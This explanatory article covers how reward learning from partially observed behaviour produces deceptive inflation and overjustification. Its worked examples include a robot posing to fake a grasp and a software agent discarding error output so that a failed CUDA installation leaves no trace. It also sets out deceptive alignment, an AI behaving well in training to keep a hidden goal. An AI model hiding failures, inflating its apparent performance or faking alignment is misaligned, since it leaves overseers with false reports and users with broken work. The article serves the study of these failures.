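# Deceptive inflation and overjustification when human evaluators see only part of an AI's behaviour

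## How reward learning from human comparisons works, and what evaluators may not see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare examples of what the system did, a program infers from their choices what they value, and further training steers the system towards behaviour that scores well by those inferred values. Developers use RLHF and its variants to tune large language models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Earlier theory assumed that evaluators could see everything that mattered. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and proves that, under certain conditions, training must lead the system to look better than it is (deceptive inflation), give up real value to avoid being underrated (overjustification), or do both.

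*Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray on joint work with DeepMind, shows the problem in a clip of a simulated robot whose task was to grasp objects. The robot learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object. Evaluators believed that it was holding the object and approved, because an empty hand in front of the object could look the same on camera as a real grasp.

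The robot could have learned this behaviour without meaning to fool anyone. It began by moving at random, and the movements that evaluators approved of became more common. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This gave the evaluators better information without changing their goals.

The procedure behind that robot runs in a loop. From time to time, a person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. A program then fits a reward model, a function that scores behaviour, to best explain the person's picks so far, and reinforcement learning adjusts the system to score higher. New comparisons focus on pairs of clips for which the reward model's predictions are least certain. OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with only about 900 bits of feedback (one pick between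 two clips supplies at most one bit). This took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

So the evaluator saw only a small part of what the robot did. A reward model can fill in the gaps between clips, and more clips help. The problem in the grasping task was different. Each clip lacked information the evaluator needed, so a thousand more from the same camera, without the white lines, would have done little to help distinguish a grasp from a hand in front of the lens.

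### Policies, returns and true value

In reinforcement learning, a *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For the robot, it includes the distance between hand and object, which the flat picture leaves out. The system takes an *action* in each state, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state, and training changes this rule. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states the system passes through during an episode.

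A *reward function* R attaches a number to every state according to the evaluator's own values, whether or not the evaluator can see which state the system is in. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its *return*, G:

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, unless γ = 1, in which case the return is a plain sum of the rewards. The *true value* J of a policy is the average return of the trajectories it produces, weighted by how often each occurs.

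A toy version of the robot, with invented numbers, shows how the terms fit together. Let every episode last three moments, let γ be 1, and let a state be worth 1 if the hand is holding the object and 0 otherwise. Three trajectories are possible:

| Trajectory | States | Return G |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | start, holding, holding | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Miss | start, beside the object, beside the object | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
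| Pose | start, in front of the object, in front of the object | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

Suppose one policy reaches for the object and succeeds 70% of the time. Its true value is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4. A second policy always moves the hand in front of the object and has a true value of 0. Anyone who knew R could calculate these values and choose the reaching policy.

Nobody has R written down. For some tasks, an engineer can try to write it. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the robot trained on it did flip, though much less elegantly than the one trained on human choices. For "a helpful answer" or "a well-installed piece of software", it is hard to know how to start writing such a formula, which is why inferring R from people's choices is appealing.

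### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Working backwards requires an assumption about how values turn into choices. The usual one is the Boltzmann rule, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. An evaluator who compares trajectories A and B picks A with probability

P(A over B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two trajectories have equal returns, the evaluator picks each with probability one half. As the gap in returns grows, the probability of picking the better trajectory approaches 1. The number β measures how sharply the evaluator responds to that gap. The evaluator picks almost at random when β is near zero and nearly always picks the better trajectory when β is high.

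The grasp's return is 2 higher than the miss's, so with β = 1, an evaluator who sees both trajectories in full picks the grasp with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. In the other 12% of comparisons, the evaluator picks the miss by mistake. The same evaluator splits 50–50 between the miss and the pose, since the hand picks nothing up in either.

The rule simplifies how people actually choose. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the assumption optimistic, because they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad as those that arise under it.

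If the rule does hold, and evaluators see whole trajectories, then enough comparisons pin down the return. The argument takes three lines:

1. Repeat the comparison of A and B often enough, and the share of picks for A settles at P = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))).
2. The sigmoid can run backwards, so P yields the gap: G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) × ln(P/(1 − P)).
3. Keep B fixed as a reference and repeat with every other trajectory in the place of A. Every return now follows, apart from one unknown number, G(B), which all of them share.

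In the toy case, evaluators choose the grasp over the miss 88% of the time, so the grasp's score is higher by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. They choose the pose over the miss 50% of the time, so those two scores are equal. The comparisons don't determine the miss's own score, so a learner might set it at 100, which would put the grasp at 102 and the pose at 100.

That error is harmless because finding the best policy requires knowing the returns only up to an additive constant. Adding 100 to every return raises every policy's average return by 100, so the reaching policy averages 101.4 and the posing policy 100. The reaching policy still leads by 1.4, as it does under the true returns.

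The general result comes from Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They also showed that comparisons of whole trajectories, even with unlimited data, determine the return only up to a constant. The comparisons do not determine the reward of individual states or steps, because different rewards can add up to the same returns. For instance, a reward function might give extra reward early for reaching a promising position and subtract it later. Such rearrangements are called potential shaping. They shift the return of every complete trajectory by the same constant, which may be zero, so they never change which policy is best.

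The result depends heavily on two premises, as Skalse and colleagues stress. The first is infinite data, so that each choice probability is known exactly. The second is that evaluators make mistakes exactly as the Boltzmann rule prescribes. Oddly, an evaluator who never made mistakes would reveal less, because always picking the better trajectory shows only the order of the returns. In the Boltzmann model, the rate of mistakes also shows how far apart the returns are.

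Knowing how an evaluator ranks outcomes is not always enough to tell which policy is better. Suppose an evaluator always ranks a firm grip above a loose grip and a loose grip above a miss. One policy always gets the loose grip, and another gets the firm grip half the time and misses the other half. If a firm grip is worth 2 and a miss 0, the second policy averages a true value of 1. The first policy is better if a loose grip is worth 1.5 and worse if it is worth 0.1, but the evaluator's ranking is the same in both cases.

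Still, this result is reassuring in principle. Reward learning leads to the right policy if evaluators see all of the AI's behaviour, their choices follow the Boltzmann model, and the data is unlimited. Lang and colleagues kept the last two assumptions but let evaluators see only part of the behaviour.

### What the evaluator sees and what the evaluator believes

They did so with two additions. One is an *observation function*, O, which maps each state to what the evaluator sees of it. In the toy case, O maps "holding" and "in front of the object" to the same picture, a hand over an object, and maps "beside the object" to a different picture. Applying O to each state in a trajectory produces the clip that the evaluator watches, so the grasp and the pose give identical clips. (Lang and colleagues also treat observations that involve chance, such as those from a noisy camera, but several of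 their results assume that each state always looks the same.) The policy acts on the full state, so O limits only the human feedback.

The other addition is the *evaluator's belief*, B. Someone who watches an ambiguous clip does not judge the pixels. They form a view of what probably happened and judge that. B records these views as a table, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each trajectory that might lie behind it:

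| What the evaluator sees | Grasp | Miss | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the object | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Hand beside the object | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 1. In the lower row, the evaluator can tell from the view which trajectory occurred. In the upper row, a hand over the object could be either a grasp or a pose, and this evaluator gives the grasp a probability of 0.8. The expected return given that view is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, which is the *apparent return* of both the grasp and the pose. If the evaluator saw everything, each trajectory would have its own row with a single 1 in it, and the ordinary Boltzmann rule would apply unchanged.

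A figure like 0.8 might come from Bayesian reasoning. An evaluator who expects the robot to grasp four times as often as it poses, and who knows that both look the same on camera, should assign probability 0.8 to a grasp and 0.2 to a pose. The belief therefore depends on an expectation about the policy. That expectation might have been quite accurate early in training, but training changes the policy, and nothing in the model makes the evaluator update the expectation to match. If the robot comes to pose in every episode, the evaluator still assigns probability 0.8 to a grasp.

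Lang and colleagues' model allows the evaluator to hold any beliefs, even less sensible ones than these, as long as each row sums to 1. A suspicious evaluator could assign 0.3 to the grasp and 0.7 to the pose, and would then underrate a robot that had picked the object up.

### Why evaluators misjudge, and what agents do out of sight

Evaluators can reach a wrong verdict for reasons other than a limited view. They may lack *time*, as when they have five minutes to read a log of several thousand lines that contains everything they need. They may also lack *expertise*, and read every line of a mathematical proof without noticing that one step fails. When they lack *information*, more time or expertise may not help, because two different events can look the same to them. For example, a robotics expert could study the picture of the hand all afternoon and still have to guess what happened.

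The formal results model evaluators who lack information. They could be extended fairly easily to evaluators who lack time by defining the observation as whatever the evaluator reads, so that the unread part of a log counts as unseen. Lack of expertise is harder to model. The evaluator in the model always knows what each trajectory would be worth and is unsure only about which one took place, while the reader of the faulty proof sees all of it but misjudges its value. In practice the three shortages often occur together, and evidence about one is at best indirect evidence about the others.

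Users of current AI products often see only part of what the AI does. In 2024, Lang and colleagues gave the example of ChatGPT's use of the web. Users gave an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down without seeing the online content that the model had drawn on, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on such feedback. Far more of the work now happens out of users' view because of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through many actions of their own. In Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, the main agent can hand a job to a "subagent", which searches files or reads logs in a separate context and "returns only the summary". The user's transcript shows the delegation as a single row with the subagent's name and a few words about the task.

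Users can now inspect the hidden work by reopening finished subagents from a task menu, according to Anthropic's list of changes for 6 November 2026. But they have to think to look, and subagents are meant to keep that detail out of the main conversation. Users are even further removed from the work of agents that run unattended. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes how to build systems that sleep most of the time, wake when an event arrives, and "take actions without direct supervision" before reporting back.

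A person who rates such work from the report alone is like the evaluator watching the robot hand, except that the agent writes the report itself, whereas the camera stayed in place whatever the robot did. Lang and colleagues set this complication aside by assuming that what evaluators see depends on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions.

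## What is learned from partial views, and the two failures defined

Sometimes an evaluator sees only part of a trajectory, but the training program treats the evaluator's choices as judgments of the whole trajectory. Lang and colleagues showed that in this case, with enough comparisons, the reward model learns how good each trajectory looks to the evaluator, and further training produces the policy that looks best.

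### From choices to apparent return

For any trajectory x, which the evaluator sees as the clip O(x), the apparent return is

G_obs(x) = Σ B(z | O(x)) × G(z), summed over all trajectories z.

For the robot hand, this calculation gave 1.6 for both the grasp and the pose. Four steps lead from there to what the program learns:

1. The evaluator follows the Boltzmann rule but can apply it only to apparent returns, so the probability of picking x over y is P = σ(β(G_obs(x) − G_obs(y))).
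2. The program assumes that the evaluator saw everything. It looks for a return function G̃ that satisfies P = σ(β(G̃(x) − G̃(y))).
3. With unlimited comparisons, running the sigmoid backwards gives the gap between x and y, just as it did with full sight. The program takes this for the gap in true returns, but it is the gap in apparent returns, G_obs(x) − G_obs(y).
4. For every trajectory x, then, G̃(x) = G_obs(x) + a constant, and the constant is as harmless as before.

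The mistake can't be detected from the choices, because G_obs fits all of them perfectly. With β = 1, the evaluator of the robot hand picks either a grasp or a pose over a miss with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)), or about 83%, and splits 50–50 between a grasp and a pose. The program therefore assigns both grasps and poses a value 1.6 higher than a miss.

Reinforcement learning then optimises for the highest average apparent return, J_obs. The policy that reaches for the object and succeeds 70% of the time has an apparent value of 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12. The policy that always poses has one of 1.6, so training favours it, although its true value is 0. Lang and colleagues state the general result that, given unlimited comparisons and observations that involve no chance, a policy is optimal under ordinary reward learning if it maximises J_obs.

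J and J_obs average the same returns with different weights. J weights each trajectory by how often the policy produces it, and J_obs by how much probability the evaluator gives it on average. For a robot that always poses, grasps have a weight of 0 in J and 0.8 in J_obs.

Step 3 of the derivation fails if observations involve chance, because the same trajectory can then produce different clips. The overall probability of picking the trajectory is an average over those clips, and applying the inverse sigmoid to that average doesn't give the average apparent return. The derivation also assumes that the program can assign a return to each trajectory as a whole. Many reward models instead score individual states and add up the scores, and there may be no set of state scores that adds up to G_obs exactly.

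Leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the policy directly from people's choices, but it still fits an implicit reward to them. Lang and colleagues argue that choices made from partial views lead it to the same G_obs.

J_obs would equal J if the evaluator knew the AI's exact policy and reasoned about it as an ideal Bayesian. Lang and colleagues call such an evaluator unrealistic. Suppose a robot grasps the object in half of its episodes and poses in the other half, and the evaluator knows this. When the evaluator sees a hand over the object, it gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, so every episode has an apparent return of 1, which is also the true average. But the evaluator still underrates each grasp by 1 and overrates each pose by 1.

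### Overestimation and underestimation

Because opposite errors can cancel out in this way, Lang and colleagues count them separately. For a trajectory x, the overestimation error is

E⁺(x) = max(0, G_obs(x) − G(x)),

and the underestimation error is

E⁻(x) = max(0, G(x) − G_obs(x)).

A trajectory's overestimation error and underestimation error cannot both be above zero. A pose has an overestimation error of 1.6, and a grasp has an underestimation error of 0.4. A policy's average errors, Ē⁺ and Ē⁻, are the means of these two errors over the trajectories it produces. For the reaching policy, Ē⁺ is 0 and Ē⁻ is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

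Subtracting Ē⁻ from Ē⁺ gives J_obs − J, the net amount by which a policy looks better than it is. Later work sometimes uses only this net amount. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) defines a policy's evaluation error as J_obs − J and treats a favourable gap as a "deceptive advantage". The net amount is enough to explain how a worse policy can be rated above a better one, but it can't distinguish a policy that gets undeserved credit from one that gets more of the credit it deserves, and those call for different responses.

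A change of policy can raise or lower each error, so there are four kinds of behaviour. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrated two of them with examples from his childhood in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. His parents wanted the house clean, and he wanted to go out and play. The table adds invented examples for the other two.

| Change in the error | Example | Evaluator's picture | Apparent value |
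|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation rises ("inflating") | The child sweeps dirt under the couch | Less accurate | Pushed up |
| Overestimation falls | The child lifts the couch to show the dirt | More accurate | Pushed down |
| Underestimation rises | The child scrubs the cellar and tells nobody | Less accurate | Pushed down |
| Underestimation falls ("justifying") | The child carries the broom past the parents | More accurate | Pushed up |

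Lang and colleagues call changes that reduce accuracy misleading and those that improve it informing. Training to maximise J_obs encourages both inflating, which misleads, and justifying, which informs. It discourages the child from lifting the couch, even though that would be useful to the parents.

### Deceptive inflation

A policy π exhibits *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if

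Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(reference) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(reference).

In deceptive inflation, evaluators overestimate the AI's behaviour more, and it looks better overall. Lang and colleagues took these two requirements from *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), which counts a system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs while pursuing some goal other than the truth. Higher overestimation error represents the false beliefs, and higher apparent value represents the other goal.

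The robot hand shows why both requirements are needed. Suppose the reference is the reaching policy, with a success rate of 70%, the best the robot can manage. A robot that poses half the time and misses the other half raises the overestimation error from 0 to 0.8, but its apparent value is only 0.8, below the reference's 1.12, so training would not favour it. If a better gripper raised the success rate to 90%, apparent value would rise to 1.44 with no overestimation, because the robot would actually succeed more often. The policy that always poses meets both requirements, with an overestimation error and an apparent value of 1.6 each.

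Without a reference policy, it would be hard to say how much an honest policy should tell the evaluator. Emmons described a thought experiment about a robot that stands still in a room with an unread phone book. It leaves its owner worse informed than a robot that reads the phone book aloud would, but few people would call it deceptive. Two things keep the definition from classifying it as deceptive. First, the definition counts only errors about the return, so it ignores facts the evaluator doesn't care about. Second, for their main results, Lang and colleagues use a reference policy that is best by the evaluator's true values, and such a policy has to do more than inform the evaluator.

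Filan pointed out that this choice has odd effects. If the best policy itself leaves evaluators with false beliefs, an AI that misleads them somewhat less does not count as deceptive. If the best policy happens to teach evaluators a great deal as a by-product, an ordinary AI that teaches them less could count as deceptive for failing to match a policy nobody knows how to build. Emmons said the team had considered letting users of the definition choose any reference policy, but found that the choice changed the definition's meaning so much that people could easily misapply it. He also thought their main theorem would probably fail for an arbitrary reference policy.

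### Overjustification

A policy π exhibits *overjustification* relative to a reference policy if

Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(reference) and J(π) < J(reference).

A policy shows overjustification when evaluators underestimate it less than they underestimate a reference policy, but it does worse by their true values. Reducing underestimation is good in itself, but it becomes a failure when the policy achieves it by giving up something the evaluators value more.

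Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and leave 45 for deciding what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour on the details, the advisor understands the week better but has no time to give direction. Similarly, the child in Emmons's broom example takes a longer route through the living room to be seen working, which slows the cleaning and disturbs parents who are trying to watch television.

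The term "overjustification" comes from psychology, where the *overjustification effect* means that people who receive an outside reward for something they already enjoy can lose their own interest in it and come to depend on the reward. The comparison is loose, since the policies in the theory have no interest to lose, but in both cases effort to win outside approval displaces the work itself.

The robot hand can overjustify too, if it has one more option. Suppose that after grasping the object it can tilt its wrist so that the camera shows its fingers closed around it. Holding the object at this angle is slightly less useful, so the trajectory has a return of 1.7 instead of 2, but the evaluator can be certain of what happened. Again the robot succeeds 70% of the time. These are its options when the evaluator is trusting and gives the grasp a probability of 0.8 on seeing a hand over the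 object:

| Policy | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (reference) | 1.4 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Reach, then tilt | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pose | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Always miss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tilting is overjustification because it looks better than plain reaching, is worth less, and removes all the underestimation. This trusting evaluator would still rate the pose highest. For a suspicious evaluator who gives the grasp a probability of only 0.3, plain reaching has an apparent value of 0.42 and posing 0.6, while tilting keeps its 1.19 and ranks highest. Compared with plain reaching, the suspicious evaluator loses 0.21 of true value through suspicion, and the trusting one loses 1.4 through trust.

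Filan suggested seeing overjustification as a tax that people pay for reasonable caution, and Emmons largely agreed. Emmons thought it exposes a tension between having a task done well and being kept informed about it, rather than a new danger. He called it a hopeful force, since the same training that encourages an AI to hide its failures also encourages it to show its real successes. Filan compared it to costly signalling in economics, where people prove a quality by paying for a display that others couldn't afford. Emmons replied that in overjustification the evaluator bears the loss, while the AI gets the higher score.

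The last two rows of the table show that a policy can meet the definition of overjustification without justifying anything to the evaluator. A robot that always misses meets it because it produces no grasps for anyone to underrate and its true value is lower. The posing robot meets both definitions, even though it shows the evaluator nothing true. Unlike deceptive inflation, overjustification does not require a policy to look better than the reference. This gap does little harm when a policy maximises J_obs, since such a policy never looks worse than any other. For other policies, falling underestimation and falling value may only mean that an AI is failing more often.

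### Overrated but optimal, underrated but suboptimal

Lang and colleagues built an example in which overrated policies can be good or bad, and so can underrated ones. An agent picks one of four actions, a, b, c or d, each of which normally leads to the state of the same name, and then the episode ends. (A one-step problem like this is called a bandit.) The evaluator can't tell state a from state b, or state c from state d, and gives each member of the pair a probability of one half. States a and b therefore have the same apparent return, halfway between their true rewards, and the same holds for c and d. In each case one action is unreliable and sometimes leads to a different state.

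The paper specifies only the order of the rewards. The numbers here are invented to fit.

| Outcome | Rewards of a, b, c, d | Unreliable action | Training picks | Apparent value | True value | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal, underrated | 10, −20, 8, 6 | d lands in b 10% of the time | c | 7 | 8 | a, worth 10 |
| Suboptimal, overrated | 10, −20, 8, 12 | d lands in b 10% of the time | c | 10 | 8 | a, worth 10 |
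| Optimal, overrated | 10, 8, 4, 0 | a lands in d 50% of the time | b | 9 | 8 | b, worth 8 |
| Optimal, underrated | 10, 8, 4, 0 | b lands in d 50% of the time | a | 9 | 10 | a, worth 10 |

In the top row, action a has the highest return, 10, but it looks exactly like b, which returns −20. Both appear to return (10 − 20)/2 = −5, so training avoids them. Actions c and d both appear to return 7, and training selects c because d occasionally leads to b. The evaluator therefore gets an action worth 8, believes it is worth 7, and never learns that a return of 10 was available.

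In the second row, only the reward of state d changes, from 6 to 12. Training still picks c, for the same reason as before, and c is still worth 8. But d, which the evaluator confuses with c, is now better than c instead of worse, so the policy goes from underrated to overrated without any change in what the agent does. Lang and colleagues conclude that training on J_obs selects for looking good, not for misleading anyone as such. Whether the resulting policy is overrated depends partly on what else could have produced the same view.

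Both definitions depend on a comparison with the best policy. In the third row, the evaluator overrates the chosen action by 1, but there is no deceptive inflation because that action is itself the best policy. In the top row, the evaluator underrates c by 1 but would have underrated a by 15. Choosing c reduces underestimation but lowers true value by 2, so it is overjustification even though the evaluator still underrates the agent. Finding only that people overrate or underrate an AI therefore doesn't establish either failure. An auditor would also need some idea of what a better policy would have done and how that would have looked to the evaluator.

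### Appearances of good and bad luck

A policy can also gain by changing what evaluators believe about events it did not influence. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the agent starts at random in state a, b or c. From a, it can go straight to c or pass through b first. From b, it always moves to c, where it stays. An episode has three moments. The evaluator recognises c but can't tell a from b.

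The view therefore depends on how long the agent takes to reach c. If it spends two moments outside c, it must have started in a and passed through b. If it spends only one, it might have started in either a or b. Suppose the evaluator gives each start a probability of one half, c is worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.9 (the numbers are again invented).

Suppose that starting in a is bad luck, worth −10, and that b is worth 2. The agent can't undo a bad start, but it can improve matters by passing through b:

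- Through b, the true return is −10 + 0.9 × 2 = −8.2. The evaluator knows exactly what happened, so the apparent return is also −8.2.
- Straight to c, the true return is −10. The evaluator can't rule out a start in b, so the apparent return is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 2 = −4.

An agent trained on apparent returns goes straight to c. This is deceptive inflation, since the agent loses 1.8 in true value but looks 4.2 better because the evaluator can no longer be sure that the episode began badly. Similarly, a builder who takes over a house with a hidden defect could repair it, which would do some good but reveal the defect, or plaster over it, which would make the house look as if it might have been sound all along.

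If the signs are reversed, starting in a is good luck, worth 10, and b is worth −2. Going straight to c has a true return of 10 but an apparent return of only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4. Passing through b has a true and apparent return of 8.2. Training now produces overjustification, in which the agent detours through b and gives up 1.8 of true return to reveal good luck that it did nothing to bring about.

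In both versions, the agent's actions don't affect its start, so an evaluator who wanted to judge the agent's decisions could ignore the start. This is difficult when evaluators compare whole trajectories, because they then score everything that happened, including luck. The agent therefore gains from making its luck look good.

### Whether to call it deception

The robot hand fooled people without any plan to do so, and opinions differ on whether to call this "deception". The disagreement matters in practice because the word is used for several quite different problems.

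Park and colleagues define deception broadly, as a regular pattern of causing false beliefs that serves some end other than the truth. The AI need not have beliefs or goals. Their examples include chatbots that agree with whatever a user seems to think, and digital organisms that learned to play dead during a safety test because it removed variants that reproduced too fast. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same short title, describes false beliefs that secure "self-beneficial outcomes". For a policy trained on J_obs, the benefit would be a higher score.

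*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates a narrower definition of deception that Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt proposed in 2023. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe the claim. The definition infers belief and intention from behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. It intends an outcome if some other policy would be just as good for it were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

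They illustrate this with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it can defend or retreat. An opponent sees only the army's action and wants to attack only a weak army. The army gains 2 if it escapes attack and 1 if its action suits its strength. Retreating suits a weak army. If the opponent attacks whenever it sees a retreat, a weak army gets 2 by defending and only 1 by retreating. So it defends, and the opponent takes it for a strong one. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat and get 3. It therefore defends to prevent an attack, which makes the deception intentional.

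The test gives an unclear answer for the robot hand. If evaluators approved every clip regardless of what it showed, posing would have no advantage over reaching, which suggests that approval was the point of posing. But the test applies to agents, which this framework defines as systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects. After training, the hand would keep posing regardless, although the hand and its training process together would adapt. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, instead ask whether the system was designed as it is in order to cause the outcome. By that standard, the hand would not count as intending to deceive, since nobody built it to fool evaluators. The definition of deceptive inflation avoids the question because it does not refer to intention.

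*Deceptive alignment* is a different idea. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes a hypothetical AI that has a goal of its own, understands that training will change it if it performs badly, and behaves well to keep that goal. In their example, the trainers want a robot to go to corner A of a grid, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B. There are two training episodes and three later ones. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and can go to B in all three later ones.

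An evaluator with a perfect view of both training episodes would see the robot go to A, as intended, and rate it correctly, so the overestimation error in training would be zero. Deceptive alignment can therefore persist even when evaluators see all of the AI's behaviour in training, whereas deceptive inflation requires them to misjudge the behaviour they are evaluating.

The objection to the broad usage is an old one. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes that philosophers have faulted the traditional definition of deceiving, which is causing someone to believe what is false, because it includes honest mistakes. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes the same point with a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit this to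 the user. A quarter of the time, the program trades and does not admit it, which looks like a cover-up. But the tosses are independent, and nothing selected the silence for its effect on the user.

The robot hand differs from the coins because its behaviour came from training. Posing became common because evaluators took it for a grasp, so their false belief helps explain why the behaviour exists. Emmons used this point to answer a related objection from Filan, in which a robot opens a refrigerator door and its owner, who reasons very badly, concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. Emmons replied that the definition fits ordinary ideas of deception best when the policy results from an optimisation process. Training might well select for opening the door if this earned the robot approval, but otherwise would not favour it. However, the inequalities do not depend on where a policy came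 from, and one chosen by tossing coins could satisfy them. Shkolnikov's example is therefore a fair objection to the definition as written, but has much less force against policies trained to maximise J_obs.

Other critics want evidence about what goes on inside the system. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that deception requires an agent to mislead another while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the language model considers false. The policies in Lang and colleagues' theory act on the full state, so they have access to the facts. But they need not represent what the evaluator believes, and without such a representation they can hardly be trying to change that belief.

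Such requirements are hard to check for language models. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), whether a misleading answer is strategic or a reflex depends on what the model believes, and those beliefs shift easily with the context. Shkolnikov suggests comparing how a model treats two falsehoods, denying a trade that took place, which protects its gains, and admitting to one that never happened, which gains it nothing. If the model favours only the profitable falsehood, that is some evidence that the advantage of misleading people affects its answers. In experiments on two families of openly available models, Shkolnikov found behaviour that looked deceptive but lacked the supposed mechanism. Other tests gave direct evidence that what the recipient knew could affect a model's preference for misleading them.

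The best argument for the broad usage is that people can apply it. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, compares each agent's report with a record of what the agent did. It counts a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user, whatever the agent intended, and does not penalise failures that the agent reports faithfully. Park and colleagues add that the harm to the person misled is much the same whether or not the AI intended to mislead, and that philosophical debates about AI beliefs should not delay a response. Shkolnikov accepts the broad definition as useful for classifying risks but finds it too coarse to explain why a model behaved as it did.

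That seems a sensible distinction, because the remedy depends on the explanation. Adding white lines to the scene was enough to stop the robot hand from fooling its evaluators. But a system that understood what its evaluators could see, and meant to exploit it, might look for another blind spot. And if a robot is behaving well only until training ends, a better view of its training episodes will show only good behaviour. So "deceptive inflation" is a reasonable name for what training on apparent returns can produce, provided that nobody treats an instance of it as proof that the system planned to deceive.

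## Two worked examples from installing software

A software agent has more control over what its evaluator sees than the robot hand did, because some commands write more to a log than others. Lang and colleagues built two small examples around such commands, in which an agent works in a user's terminal and the evaluator reads only the log file. Missing output in the log may conceal a failure in Example A and a success in Example B.

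In the formal model, observations depend only on the state of the world, so the examples treat "failed with an error message" and "failed without one" as two different states. The agent influences the log by choosing a command that can lead to one or the other. Each episode has a starting state and three further steps, with no discounting, and the evaluator only considers explanations that fit the log. Real logs may run to thousands of lines, but these have only a few, so everything can be calculated by hand.

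### Example A: hiding a failed installation

The user wants CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. It needs Nvidia's drivers, which always install without trouble and are worth 1. The agent then has three options:

- It can install CUDA openly, so that the log records either a success or an error.
- It can run the same command with "2> /dev/null" at the end. Programs send error messages through a separate channel, numbered 2, and this addition discards whatever comes through it. A success still appears in the log, but a failure leaves no trace.
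- It can stop.

A working CUDA installation is worth 10 and a failed one is worth −5. A failure that the agent hides is worth −5 − r, because the user can't start fixing a problem they don't know about. In this example, r is 1 and the installation succeeds half the time.

When the log confirms the drivers and then goes quiet, the agent may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure. Call the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure the evaluator's suspicion, h. With h = 0.5, the possible endings look like this:

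| After installing the drivers | Log entry for CUDA | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs, with either command | Success | 1 + 10 = 11 | 11 |
| The open attempt fails | Error | 1 − 5 = −4 | −4 |
| The suppressed attempt fails | None | 1 − 6 = −5 | 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2 |
| The agent stops | None | 1 | −2 |

The evaluator can't tell which command produced a success, but this makes no difference, since both successes are worth 11. Averaging over success and failure gives the value of each policy:

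| Policy | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install openly | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install with errors suppressed | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |

(The agent could also skip the drivers, but CUDA then always fails, and no such policy looks better than −3.)

The open installation is best, but the suppressed one looks better by 1, so standard reward learning picks it. This is deceptive inflation because overestimation rises from 0 to 1.5 and apparent value rises from 3.5 to 4.5. In the interview with Filan, Emmons described an agent that discovers the suppression command through random exploration and finds that it gets much better feedback whenever it uses the command.

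How suspicious would the evaluator have to be to prevent this? The two commands look identical when they succeed, so only failures matter. An open failure has an apparent return of −4. A quiet log has an apparent return of

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

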